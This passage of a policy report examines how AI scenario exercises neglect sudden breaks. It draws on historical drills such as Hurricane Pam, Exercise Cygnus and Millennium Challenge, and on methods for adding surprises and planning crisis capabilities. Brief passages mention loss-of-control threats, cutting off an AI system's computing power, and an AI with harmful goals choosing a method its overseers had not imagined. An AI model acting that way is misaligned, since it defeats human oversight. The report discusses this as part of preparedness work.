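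The main indicators would also miss many breaks that have nothing to do with take-off:

| Indicator | Before a take-off | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research that AI performs | Should rise early, but mainly company staff would see it | War, market crash, political ban |
| Length or difficulty of tasks AI can complete | Should rise, if the tests are hard enough | The same, and a jump between two tests |
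| Spending on computing power | May rise, but a better training method might not need it | A new method, a major accident |
| Productivity and employment | May change only afterwards | Most breaks that unfold within months |
| Security-related abilities | Should rise, if evaluators test models before release | Chip shortage, public rejection of AI |

An abrupt halt in AI progress would appear in the capability measures only as several months of flat results, which could also mean that companies were holding back their best models.

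Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off automatic responses. AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones without a dramatic change in policy. Their call for explicit triggers can be consistent with this warning, because a trigger can require officials to meet and reconsider a plan without deciding in advance what they will do. With this graduated response, a false alarm wastes fairly little time and effort. But someone has to call the meeting, and everyone may assume that somebody else is handling the danger, a problem Schelling included in his account of surprise.

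A government could add indicators for the missing breaks, such as delivery times for chips, borrowing by data-centre companies and draft export rules, but each would add false alarms. If ten independent indicators each gave a false alarm in 10 per cent of quiet years, about 65 per cent of quiet years would have at least one. To cut that to about 10 per cent, the government would have to make each indicator roughly ten times less prone to false alarms, and each would then miss more real breaks.

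## What did exercises achieve before past strategic surprises?

Exercises before Hurricane Katrina and Covid-19 exposed many of the weaknesses that later led to deaths, but the governments involved left many of them unfixed. Someone had usually imagined the event. In the cases we know about, failure to act on the lessons of exercises did more harm than failure to imagine the event, although the way we learn of such cases exaggerates the difference.

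### Naval games and the kamikaze

Between the world wars, students at the US Naval War College played many war games that simulated a war with Japan. Chester Nimitz studied there in 1922–23 and commanded the Pacific Fleet during the Second World War. In *An Address to Naval War College* (Nimitz, 1960), he told a later class that nothing in the real war had come as a surprise, "absolutely nothing except the kamikaze tactics", meaning the suicide attacks by Japanese pilots.

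We shouldn't take Nimitz's remark too literally, because he was playing to the audience, as Sea History (2020) points out. With so many games, some were also bound to resemble later events. If each game had a 1 per cent chance of including a particular event, the chance that at least one of 200 games included it would be 87 per cent. But an organisation can play out an event and still have no good response to it. According to the U.S. Navy, American carriers "attacked" Pearl Harbor by surprise in at least four major fleet exercises before Japan did so in 1941.

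The early games often replayed historical battles, and the later ones followed War Plan Orange, the navy's plan for a war with Japan. Students played both sides under rules based on the latest estimates of each navy's strength. The speaker in a talk published by the Hoover Institution said that Newport wanted to teach officers to outthink an enemy, while the British used games more to simulate what they already planned to do.

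Navy leaders often dismissed the results. William Sims, the college's first president after the First World War, had testified against the navy secretary in Congress, which made them less receptive. The Hoover Institution's essay on the games concludes that they mattered mainly because they taught students to question assumptions, and those students later built the fleet and planned the campaigns. For many, the games were the first time they had thought about what aircraft and submarines would change. Preparing the navy this way took about twenty years and a generation of officers, so a two-hour game about an AI crisis is unlikely to have the same effect.

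Kamikaze attacks, the one admitted omission, caused heavy casualties. In the last seven months of the war, American naval forces in the Pacific suffered almost twice as many casualties as in any comparable earlier period. The U.S. Naval Institute (1946) attributed the overwhelming majority of the losses to the kamikaze campaign, though the fleet was also fighting closer to Japan. A student playing Japan could in principle have ordered suicide attacks, but the students were American officers who may not have thought of it or believed that pilots would obey.

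### Hurricane Pam left out the evacuation

In July 2004, federal, state and local officials spent five days in Baton Rouge responding to an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. The contractor IEM told the Senate Homeland Security Committee that the exercise was meant to "drive the writing" of response plans. Pam was a Category 3 hurricane with winds of 120 miles an hour, according to the weather blog AlabamaWX's *On This Date in 2004* (2017). In the scenario, its storm surge topped the levees and flooded 80 per cent of New Orleans.

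Thirteen months later, Katrina flooded the city. The hurricane killed more than 1,500 people and left tens of thousands without basic necessities for almost a week, according to the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Hurricane Katrina* (2006). As the storm approached, staff at FEMA, the federal emergency agency, wrote in internal slides that it could be worse than Pam, the similar disaster they had rehearsed.

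The exercise missed some of the worst problems because FEMA had cut its budget. Senator Susan Collins said that states had planned to simulate an evacuation from a storm that breached the levees (Government Executive, *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill*, 2006). After the cuts, they left out the evacuation and used a less severe storm. The difference matters because a broken levee keeps letting water in after the surge has dropped to a level that an intact levee would hold back.

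FEMA also postponed a follow-up session until July 2005, so officials produced no further planning documents before Katrina. The Senate committee found that Louisiana should have thought harder about filling the gaps in federal funding. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, had told President Bush that the agency lacked the resources for a catastrophe on the scale of the 2004 Asian tsunami. Brown had an interest in blaming the budget, but the cuts to Pam support his complaint.

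State and local officials said they had put ideas from Pam into practice and that this reduced the damage. They were defending their own work, but the claim is plausible because an incomplete plan can still be useful. A House committee was more critical, concluding that "lessons thought to be learned were somehow not implemented" (quoted in CNN's *Here's What We Need to Do to Prevent Another Pandemic*, 2021).

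### Britain rehearsed the virus and the scale separately

In February 2016, British health officials held Exercise Alice, about an outbreak of MERS, a deadly disease caused by a coronavirus. The imaginary outbreak grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. Participants discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people during a real MERS outbreak the year before. They drew up 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing, a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation.

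Hallett (2024) found in the *Module 1 report* that the health department never assigned the actions to anyone. The department did not complete the briefing paper or the quarantine plan. Heather Hallett chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which can compel witnesses and documents, so its evidence is unusually detailed.

Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, had the national scale that Alice lacked. More than 950 people spent three days responding to a simulated influenza pandemic that affected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. But it involved a different kind of virus and began in the seventh week of the pandemic. If cases doubled every three and a half days, seven weeks of unchecked growth would turn one case into more than 16,000. Participants could therefore practise coping with a pandemic, but not stopping one early.

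No British exercise simulated a nationwide outbreak of a new kind of disease, so nobody rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Scenario writers also risk leaving out an important combination of conditions when they reduce many combinations to a few.

But a bolder scenario might have changed little. Exercise Alice already involved a coronavirus and led participants to discuss testing and quarantine, yet the department left much of the work unfinished. Exercise Shipshape had raised contact tracing, quarantine and protective equipment in 2003, after the first British case of SARS.

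The follow-up to Cygnus shows that lessons can go unused even when senior people know about the exercise. The final report on Cygnus concluded that Britain's plans and capability were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. In February 2017, a committee of ministers discussed pandemic influenza without referring to that conclusion. The committee agreed that officials should consider a range of possible pandemics and more radical ways to control transmission, but officials left both out of their work plan. The board responsible for the plan didn't meet between November 2018 and November 2019, and by June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete.

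Officials delayed the Cygnus programme because they had moved staff to Operation Yellowhammer, which prepared for leaving the European Union without a deal. Oliver Dowden, a minister at the time, told the inquiry that this work had made the country "match fit" for Covid-19. The government had recruited about 15,000 people whom it could redeploy, and it had learned more about essential supply chains. But Hallett found that the programme would have missed its 2018 deadline even without Yellowhammer. At least 32 emergencies since 2009 had also made the Cabinet Office change its priorities, so a plan that needed two or three years without interruption was unrealistic.

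An exercise can also make a minister more confident without making the country safer, when the follow-up work is unfinished. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, said it was reassuring to hear that a board was dealing with the lessons of Cygnus.

South Korea learned more from its real outbreak. After MERS, it built up spare hospital capacity and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. It was detecting and isolating Covid-19 cases in January 2020. Britain's experience of swine flu in 2009, by contrast, was mild, and Hallett found that it gave governments a false sense of security.

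Hallett concluded that Britain would have been "far better prepared" if it had acted on its exercises. The important recommendations are easy to pick out in hindsight, and some of those from Cygnus would have helped little against a coronavirus. The conclusion is better supported for testing, because the health department said in September 2020 that an earlier study of Asian countries might have led it to start building testing systems sooner.

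### Crimson Contagion left officials little time

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion between January and August 2019. According to the City of Chicago (2019), it began with tabletop exercises and a seminar and ended with a four-day functional exercise, in which organisations practise their actual procedures. The scenario was an influenza pandemic that started in China and, according to Wikipedia's summary of the draft report, infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. The summary also lists too little funding and uncertainty about which federal agency was responsible for what as problems.

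HuffPost, citing the *New York Times*, reported that the Trump administration did little about many of these lessons. This is a weaker case of inaction than Cygnus, because the administration had four and a half months to act, while the British government had more than three years. The US exercise ended on 16 August, HHS produced its draft report in October, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention learned of the outbreak that became Covid-19 on 30 December. That was probably too little time to get money from Congress and build new capacity with it, but enough to settle which agency leads.

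The exercise mostly confirmed what people already knew. The Senate Homeland Security Committee (2022) found that officials and experts had warned for decades that gaps in planning would hamper the response to a new threat. Taking part may still have helped. Government Technology reported that dozens of people from Connecticut's health department participated, and many of them later led the state's response. But nobody seems to have compared them with officials who hadn't practiced.

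The exercise's resemblance to Covid-19, which news reports described as eerie, is not surprising. Governments hold pandemic exercises so often that almost any pandemic would come soon after one, and a disease that spreads around the world will resemble the scenario in many ways.

### In Millennium Challenge, the surprise came during the exercise

In the summer of 2002, US Joint Forces Command held Millennium Challenge, a $250 million exercise with 13,500 people and 42 linked computer models. It tested "rapid decisive operations", a concept for defeating an enemy quickly by combining better information with military, diplomatic and economic pressure. In the scenario, set in 2007, the American side, called Blue, faced a rogue commander in the Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, played the commander for the Red side.

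Blue issued demands with a deadline and moved ships into the Gulf. Van Riper concluded that Blue would attack, so he struck first, from air, land and sea. The attack defeated the American battle group in ten minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024). Red had sent sensitive orders by courier and signaled to aircraft with lights, which made Blue's skill at intercepting electronic messages much less useful.

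Van Riper (2002), in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, complained about how the rest of the exercise was run. The control group ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships, so that Blue could continue. From 29 July, the exercise director gave orders to Red's forces directly. Controllers had Red switch on air-defence radars and absorb the expected strikes, and later scripted the surrender of Red's troops on two of four disputed islands. The director also refused to let Red use chemical weapons.

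The organisers had practical reasons. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), William Kernan, who led Joint Forces Command, explained that real troops and aircraft took part alongside the simulation. The transport planes were available for only 36 hours, so the troops couldn't wait for chemical contamination to clear. Commercial shipping lanes forced the real ships close to shore, and the simulation copied their positions, although the navy would normally fight from beyond the horizon. The organisers also switched off some simulated ship defences, which kept attacking civilian traffic. Kernan denied that anyone had fixed the outcome in advance.

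Van Riper's report addresses only part of this. Investigators found that a modelling fault had stopped some of Blue's missiles from shooting down air-launched missiles. An expert then removed every hit by an air-launched missile, which saved only one ship. But this correction doesn't account for the ships' positions or the other disabled defences, so the sinking is weak evidence of how a real fleet would have fared.

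Restarting the exercise was reasonable, because stopping would have wasted the training of thousands of people. But the later results can't show that the concept works against an enemy who adapts, because Red was no longer free to adapt. The official verdict was also more cautious than the word "rigged" suggests. Myers (2002) wrote in *Millennium Challenge 2002* that most participants considered the exercise a success but that American forces could not yet conduct such operations on the scale desired. Kernan held back two of the four main ideas for more work.

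Blue might have avoided the surprise if it had given more weight to the information it had about the threat. Twelve days before the attack, Blue's intelligence summary described Red training for near-simultaneous missile strikes on an important American target. The day before, Red rehearsed with about two-thirds of the aircraft it planned to use, and Van Riper saw no reaction from Blue.

The Pentagon kept Van Riper's report secret until 2024. Nate Jones of the National Security Archive argues that it foreshadowed the problems of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He may be right about low-tech warfare in general, but Iraq didn't sink an American fleet, so Red's most dramatic success in the exercise remains untested.

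### Most of the failures were not failures of imagination

The table sorts the failures by the three kinds of neglect. Some cells are judgement calls, especially since an organisation that gives a threat little weight often fails to act on it too.

| Exercise | Never imagined | Imagined but given little weight | Rehearsed but not acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval games and fleet exercises | Kamikaze attacks | Games that navy leaders dismissed | Carrier attack on Pearl Harbor, at least in part |
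| Hurricane Pam | None found | Broken levees and evacuation | Further response plans |
| Alice and Cygnus | None found | A new disease at national scale | Quarantine plans and 14 lessons from Cygnus |
| Crimson Contagion | None found | Early warnings about planning gaps | Funding and agencies' roles, though time was short |
| Millennium Challenge | None found | Red's first strike | Unclear |

The British gap belongs in the second column because experts had already identified the danger. In 2018, the World Health Organization added "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown disease that could cause the next pandemic, to its list of research priorities.

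The most serious failure in the British case was inaction. Underweighting and inaction both contributed to the failures before Katrina. Only the kamikaze attacks clearly reflect a failure of imagination, so better imagination alone would have prevented few of these failures.

However, this comparison makes omission look rarer than it is. These cases were noticed because an exercise resembled the later event, so they exclude most events that nobody had imagined. The Hart-Rudman review, which started from studies instead of disasters, found that omission was widespread. The cases therefore suggest what goes wrong once an exercise includes the right event, but not how often exercises include it.

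### Nobody investigates a quiet success

We also can't learn from famous cases how often exercises work. Suppose governments hold 200 exercises, and 20 of them are followed by the event they rehearsed. Governments respond well to ten of these events and badly to the other ten. Official inquiries examine eight of the bad responses, and historians write about one of the good ones. A reader of the record would find eight failures in nine cases, or 89 per cent, although the true failure rate was 50 per cent. The other 180 exercises may have led to excellent plans or to none, but no event has tested them.

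The bias can also go the other way. Institutions have good reason to celebrate their successes, as the navy does with Newport, and a famous victory makes the training before it look wise. Some records of the Newport games are lost, so historians can't simply count the games that were misleading.

Good preparation may also keep an event so small that it is forgotten. In March 2015, English hospitals rehearsed the arrival of several Ebola patients and found that they would struggle to treat them all at once. The health service soon set up a programme for dangerous infectious diseases, which later included eight specialist beds for patients with airborne diseases. Hallett counts this work and the response to Ebola as successes in handling small outbreaks. Britain had only three Ebola patients during the West African epidemic, and none infected anyone else. But border screening and luck may also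 explain this, and the exercise came too late to affect much of the response.

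## Which methods bring breaks into an exercise, and at what cost?

Organisers can add a sudden break to almost any exercise in an afternoon if someone can name it. Computer searches can also find dangerous combinations that people overlooked. But no method reliably produces an event that is missing from its inputs, so planners also need capabilities that would help in many different crises. All these methods are supported more by argument than by evidence.

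### Adding an event by hand

The simplest change is to add a wild card to a finished set of scenarios. The organisers choose an event, give it a date and add it to each scenario. Participants work out which parts of their plan would fail and what they would do instead. The same event can matter much more in some scenarios than in others. A six-month halt in chip deliveries might be a nuisance in Slow Burn, where few organisations depend on AI, but an emergency in Transformation Economy, where most do.

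Adding a wild card to an exercise takes little work because nobody has to rewrite the scenarios. It also brings in breaks that writers would otherwise drop when choosing which futures to keep. But direct evidence that it improves plans is hard to find. Participants can also easily dismiss a wild card with no history, and they may return to their original plan as soon as the session ends.

Building scenarios from events makes a team describe how a break unfolds, which most methods leave vague. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007), a survey of techniques, notes that most methods give more attention to the logic behind a scenario than to how people create the story. An event-based team might start with an American ban on foreign access to leading AI models, then ask who would respond in the first week, how others would react, and where things would stand a year later. Because the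 team writes the path as well as the end point, a temporary shock stays in the story even if everything later returns to normal.

If each of five later decisions could go three ways, the opening event leads to 3⁵ = 243 stories. A team can write only a few of them, and will probably choose the ones it finds easiest to imagine.

### Starting from the failure

A team can also begin with a disastrous outcome and work back to its causes, as Rowe and colleagues did to find warning signs for horizon scanning. There is good reason to look for several causes, because many chains of events can lead to the same future. An ordinary scenario follows only one chain, so someone who watches for its start may miss the others (Wright, Cairns and colleagues, 2019, *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*).

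Suppose a hospital asks what could leave it without AI services for six months. The cause might be a chip shortage, a foreign export ban, the supplier's bankruptcy or a security flaw that forces a shutdown. All four would harm the hospital because its staff can no longer work without the service. A usable manual process would leave it better prepared for all four, and for causes nobody had thought of.

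Wright and colleagues use Aristotle's four kinds of cause to help teams find causes. A team can ask which event sets off the next, what might change abruptly (as water does when it freezes), which laws or institutions would help or hinder the change, and who would want it. Burt (2007), in *Why are we surprised at surprises?*, took a related approach for the British energy industry, combining scenarios with system analysis to look for conditions that could lead to a discontinuity. Asking about causes in this way may reveal breaks with no recent example, but only to people who know the system well.

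Working backwards can also make a failure seem too likely, because the team keeps looking for causes until it has a convincing story. One remedy is to have another group criticise the story. Wright and colleagues describe a study by Schweiger and colleagues that compared consensus-seeking discussion with two forms of organised conflict. In devil's advocacy, one group criticises another's proposal. In dialectical inquiry, groups develop rival proposals and debate the assumptions behind them. Participants thought both forms produced better outcomes and questioned assumptions better than consensus-seeking discussion did, but the decisions may not actually have been better. Badly managed conflict could make it harder for a group to work together afterwards.

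### Running a plan through thousands of futures

In robust decision making, a method from RAND, analysts start with a plan and look for the conditions that would make it fail. They define what would count as failure and build a simulation in which each uncertain factor can vary within a range. They run the plan through thousands of combinations of values, then use an algorithm to find what the failures have in common. They then change the plan and run it again.

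Here is an example with invented numbers. A ministry tests its plan for AI services in 10,000 simulated futures, which vary in the length of a chip shortage, the price of computing power and the share of work that depends on AI. The plan fails in 1,200 of them. The algorithm finds that 1,100 futures combine a shortage of more than eight months with a dependence above 40 per cent, and that the plan fails in 1,000 of those. The two conditions therefore

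- account for 1,000 / 1,200 = 83 per cent of all the failures
- lead to failure in 1,000 / 1,100 = 91 per cent of the futures that meet them.

The ministry now knows which break to rehearse, and no expert had to judge it plausible first. The analysts chose the ranges and sampled each range evenly, so the results don't mean that the plan has a 12 per cent chance of failing.

Analysts can also group the simulated futures by how they develop over time, so that a temporary price spike remains visible. In a study of copper scarcity, analysts did this with two models because experts disagreed about whether to estimate copper demand from world population or from the total of its separate uses. A second model offers some protection against mistakes in the first, but not against mistakes they share, and these two represented supply in much the same way.

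This method suits copper because the physical side of the industry is well documented. There is no comparable model of how a government would react to the theft of a powerful AI system, and running a bad model thousands of times would mainly produce false precision.

### Polyscene searches for different stories

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes a program that searches chains of events. Analysts first list the actors, what each one wants, and the actions open to them, with each action's conditions and effects. They then choose what the organisation cares about and which outcomes should distinguish one scenario from another. A script sets the starting position from news and other data. The program returns one story for each outcome it can reach through a chain up to a fixed length.

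A story qualifies only if its events are connected and its actors have reasons for what they do. The events must also change something the organisation cares about and lead to an outcome it does not expect. The program does not rank stories by likelihood, so familiar futures have no advantage over strange ones.

Abdelwahed and colleagues ran the program on six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021. With at most five events per story, it produced eight outcomes. Across those outcomes, five of the 15 possible pairs of countries went to war, including all three pairs that actually fought in the next five years: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States.

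Five pairs picked at random would include all three that fought only about 2 per cent of the time, but random choice is too easy a standard. The starting data already classed seven pairs as tense or hostile, including those three. Compared with a list of those seven, the program only left out two. Its designers also built it after the wars, and they present the comparison as an illustration, not a proper test.

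In a second case study, on shipping, the program was sometimes right for the wrong reason. It produced a future in which container ships avoid the Suez Canal because an accident has blocked it, but the ships that diverted from December 2023 were avoiding attacks in the Red Sea. Extra stock would help a manufacturer in either case, but attacks call for naval escorts rather than the salvage crews needed to clear a blockage. The program also missed the European factory stoppages of January 2024, because a stoppage needed at least six earlier events and the limit was five.

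Some of the rules that keep stories believable also exclude breaks. In the war model, a country can launch a major attack on another only if one of them has already put pressure on the other, which rules out an attack without warning. Such rules also exclude a shock followed by complete recovery, because nothing the organisation cares about has changed by the end.

### Can a search find what nobody put in?

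Abdelwahed and colleagues state that an event missing from the model never appears in a scenario. When drought reduced traffic through the Panama Canal, the shipping company Maersk moved some cargo across Panama by rail. The program could not produce that response because its model contained no railway.

A search can still find new combinations of things that people did include. The war model has 65 types of action, which gives 65⁵, or about 1.2 billion, sequences of five, even before anyone chooses the countries. Many neglected breaks may be such combinations. Britain had rehearsed a coronavirus and a national pandemic in separate exercises, and a search over both factors would have put them together. Someone would still have had to notice that combination among many others and decide to rehearse it.

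### One group writes the catastrophe, another prices it

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes separating the people who imagine disasters from those who judge how likely they are. The proposal is modelled on an American terrorism-insurance programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened, such as a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta.

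In the proposal, an agency writes a detailed story about an AI catastrophe and sends it to underwriters, who assess risks for insurers. The underwriters estimate how often such an event would happen and what it would cost, and update their estimates for events that have already occurred. The agency combines the figures, publishes them with the story, and starts writing another. Decision-makers get a summary of the total risk instead of only the most frightening story.

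The table shows how this could work for a government. All the numbers are invented.

| Imagined event | Chance per year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month halt in chip deliveries | 2% | £20 billion | £400 million |
| AI-run attack on payment systems | 5% | £3 billion | £150 million |
| Sudden loss of access to American AI models | 1% | £5 billion | £50 million |
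| Total | | | £600 million |

Suppose incidents of kinds that have already occurred cost another £50 million a year. An analyst who looks only at the past would report £50 million, and one who adds the imagined events would report £650 million. Carpenter and colleagues allow for people imagining some disasters without a formal process. If an analyst already counts a share *π* of the imagined losses, the estimate is too low by (1 − *π*) times the total imagined losses. If *π* is a quarter, that is 0.75 × £600 million = £450 million.

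The separation is meant to keep a story's vividness from influencing its estimated probability. If the writers had put the chance of a chip halt at 10 per cent, its expected loss would have been £2 billion instead of £400 million. So the process could correct exaggeration as well as neglect, but only if the underwriters are more sceptical than the writers and have good reasons to be. If they are just as anxious, an inflated estimate could lead a regulator to ban or delay a useful technology. Carpenter and colleagues find that this is more likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to offset a bad one.

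The terrorism exercise is a precedent for only half of the proposal, because insurers in it mainly estimate losses, not probabilities. They have records of the property and workers they cover near that corner in Atlanta, but no comparable records of how often AI catastrophes happen. A detailed scenario makes losses easier to estimate but probabilities harder, since a bomb on that exact corner at 11 o'clock on a given Tuesday is almost impossible. Underwriters would have to estimate the frequency of all sufficiently similar attacks, and their estimate would depend on which attacks they counted as similar.

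Carpenter and colleagues support their case with a mathematical model and have not tried the process on AI. They suggest that running it is the best way to find out whether it is useful. They also warn that published stories of catastrophe could give attackers ideas, and that an AI system with harmful goals might choose a method its overseers had not imagined. Keeping some stories secret would reduce both risks but make it harder for governments to learn from one another.

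### From many scenarios to a list of capabilities

Capability-based planning means working out what a government must be able to do, whichever crisis occurs. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to four kinds of AI threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks that AI makes easier, and AI-enabled cyberattacks. For each threat, they choose three yes-or-no factors, such as whether someone intends the harm, and look for a scenario for each of the eight combinations. They select scenarios for variety rather than likelihood, and when several fit the same combination, they favour the more severe.

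They describe each capability as an action and its target, such as cutting off an AI system's computing power. For each scenario, raters then answer these questions:

- Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?
- How effective would it be?
- How much harm would using it cause?

The first three answers are yes or no, and the last two use three-point scales. A government can apply its own priorities to the same ratings. For example, it could list the capabilities that help in the most scenarios without serious side effects, or those that have no substitute in the worst scenarios.

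In the pilot, the researchers themselves rated only 13 of their 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every set of priorities. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of the crisis. Mobilising institutions met that test in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use met it in 32 per cent, more than any other capability.

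The researchers judged that a government would generally have to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities in advance. They put the gap between what a crisis required and what a government could improvise at 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power. For biological and cyber threats, where existing institutions could do more, they put it at 38 and 36 per cent.

Mengesha and colleagues treat these results as tentative, and the high rank of coordination may not be very informative. Nearly every crisis needs someone to take charge, so a capability described so broadly will seem useful almost everywhere. Still, their advice is sensible and takes little effort to follow. They recommend deciding now which institution would lead in each kind of crisis, and checking whether it has working contacts with AI companies and allied regulators.

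### Do general capabilities make guessing less important?

General capabilities can reduce the need to guess which break will happen, if they help enough. Suppose preparing for one particular break would halve its damage, while spending the same money on general capabilities would cut the damage from any break by 15 per cent. Specific preparation is then better only if that break accounts for more than 15 / 50 = 30 per cent of the expected damage from all breaks. Few people could justify attributing that much of the expected damage to one AI scenario.

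Wright and Goodwin (2009) suggest a similar check for strategies in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*. They ask whether an option is flexible, whether it adds diversity, and whether the organisation can insure against its failure. A ministry with two AI suppliers and a contract it can leave early can cope better with a price shock, a bankruptcy or an export ban, even if it has never considered any of them.

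But general capabilities can't replace specialised ones. Britain's preparations for leaving the European Union gave it staff it could redeploy when Covid-19 arrived, but no system for mass testing. In the AI pilot, some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If each of the 12 had a 95 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, there would be only a 54 per cent chance that all of them worked (0.95¹²). A government could have most of the capabilities and still fail because it had no legal power to shut a system down.

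The list also depends on the scenarios used to make it. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 planning scenarios behind an earlier American list of emergency capabilities concerned terrorism, which skewed the list towards that threat. The four threats they consider all involve harmful uses or behaviour of AI. None is a halt in AI progress, a market crash or a sudden loss of AI services, so a government using their method would currently learn little about how to keep hospitals running without AI.

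### What the extra breaks push out

Each added scenario takes time from the others. If an exercise divides its time equally between five scenarios and then adds three breaks, each original scenario's share falls from 20 to 12.5 per cent. Short wild cards take less time than full stories, and working back from a failure lets participants consider several breaks in one discussion. Neither method helps if nobody acts afterwards. Wright and colleagues describe a project in which senior people from several organisations accepted personal responsibility for agreed actions, but months later there was little or no sign that they had followed up.

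Organisers also risk their credibility, especially if they present several extreme events as equally deserving of attention. They can reduce this risk by starting with breaks that have happened before, such as the 2011 earthquake that closed Japanese chip factories, and changing one condition at a time. However, the strangest possibilities then come last, when participants are tired or the session has run out of time.

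Methods that look for breaks can also neglect harms that are slow and likely. Carpenter and colleagues deliberately exclude slowly changing risks, and Mengesha and colleagues preferred scenarios with a clear trigger or tangible harm. Both processes might miss a gradual loss of human influence. If hospital staff slowly lost skills because they relied on AI, and this had an 80 per cent chance of costing £1 billion a year, the expected cost would be £800 million, more than that of all three sudden events in the invented table combined. A government that asks underwriters to price sudden catastrophes should therefore ask them to price slow harms too.

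## How could neglect and preparedness be tested?

Four proposed studies could settle much of the argument about sudden breaks in AI scenario exercises. Researchers could count the breaks in a large sample of scenario sets, compare an old set with later events, run a randomised trial that ends in a surprise, and check what organisations changed after an exercise. For each study, they would need to state in advance what result would prove one side wrong. Otherwise, critics and defenders could both claim that the results support them.

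### Count breaks in a large sample of scenario sets

The earlier table of breaks covered three sets of scenarios, too few for a general claim. To count properly, researchers would first set a rule for choosing sets. They might include every set of three or more AI scenarios that a government, company or research group published from 2023 to 2026, including Chinese and American ones. They would then write a codebook that tells coders how to classify each passage, and publish it before anyone starts reading.

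The codebook needs rules for borderline cases before coding starts. For example, a change might count as a break only if it happens within twelve months and the old trend hasn't resumed two years later. Coders would record shorter shocks separately, because those can deserve preparation too. For each kind of break, such as a market crash or an abrupt halt in AI progress, they would mark whether it is absent, is mentioned or drives a scenario. They would also count the words about it, as a rough check on underweighting.

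Two people should code every set without seeing each other's answers. Copper, Mayigane and colleagues (2020), in *Simulation exercises and after action reviews*, used two independent coders for reports on 56 health-emergency exercises supported by the World Health Organization. Utheim, Gawad and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing public health preparedness and response in the European Union*, had one person classify each recommendation from 19 European exercises and reviews, and a second person reassess the result. Their method takes less work, but the second person may simply accept the first person's answer.

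Even independent coders can appear to agree more than they do. Suppose each marks a break in 10 per cent of cases. If they did so at random, they would still agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of the time, mostly on cases with no break. If they actually agree 90 per cent of the time, they have covered only

(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. Statisticians call this figure Cohen's kappa. At 0.44, the researchers should probably rewrite the codebook and try again on sets outside the main sample.

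Sample size matters just as much. Van Notten and colleagues found breaks in 11 of 22 scenario studies, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 31 to 69 per cent. The true share could therefore be under a third or over two-thirds, and that assumes the 22 studies were a random sample. Larger samples with the same share narrow the range:

| Sets coded | Sets with a break | 95 per cent interval |
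|---|---|---|
| 22 | 11 | 31–69 per cent |
| 60 | 30 | 38–62 per cent |
| 100 | 50 | 40–60 per cent |
| 400 | 200 | 45–55 per cent |

Critics and defenders would have to agree beforehand on how common a break should be. Suppose they decide that writers neglect a kind of break if it drives a scenario in fewer than a third of sets. They would reject the charge of neglect if the whole confidence interval for that share lay above a third, and uphold it if the whole interval lay below. If the break drove a scenario in 11 of 22 sets, the interval would include a third and the result would be inconclusive, but 30 of 60 would be enough to reject the charge.

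That assumes the 60 sets are independent, but some AI scenario sets share authors and reviewers. If the 60 came from 20 families of three, and sets in the same family had a correlation of 0.5, they would provide only as much information as 30 independent sets. The interval would widen to about 33 to 67 per cent, and the result would be borderline again. Researchers should therefore record who worked on each set as well as what it contains.

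The main weakness of a count is that it can't show whether an omission was a mistake. In Copper and colleagues' sample, 46 of the 56 exercises rehearsed an epidemic or pandemic, and only four rehearsed a human-made emergency. Health ministries ran most of these exercises and face far more epidemics than chemical attacks, so the imbalance isn't necessarily a mistake. The agreed threshold has to define when an omission is one. The earlier formula for expected loss is a reasonable way to set that threshold, provided that both sides state the probability and damage they assume.

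### Compare the 2024 British scenarios with what happened

A backtest compares an old scenario set with later events. The British set of January 2024 is a good candidate because its five stories list fifteen turning points for 2025, so parts of it are specific enough to check against what happened.

People who haven't read the scenarios would first draw up a list of major AI events since January 2024. They should work from sources written at the time, such as annual reviews of the news, because events that seemed important in 2024 may look trivial now. They would label each event as a break or a gradual development before anyone opened the scenarios. They should leave out new British policies, which the Government Office for Science excluded on purpose. Two other people would then give each event a score:

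- 0 if no scenario contains anything like it
- 1 if a scenario has the same theme
- 2 if a scenario has the same kind of event with a similar cause
- 3 if it also has roughly the right timing.

Neglect can be measured by comparing the share of breaks that score at least 2 with the same share for gradual developments. It would support the charge of neglect if the scenarios covered gradual developments much better, and count against it if they covered both about equally well.

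Five events already described can illustrate the scoring. They can't serve as evidence, because the selection was not blind to the scenarios. Each has a score from a strict reader and one from a generous reader:

| Event | Closest passage in the 2024 set | Strict | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models arrive, 2024 | An architectural breakthrough in 2025 revives fast progress | 1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek releases R1, January 2025 | Cheap, capable AI from authoritarian states goes on sale worldwide in 2025 | 3 | 3 |
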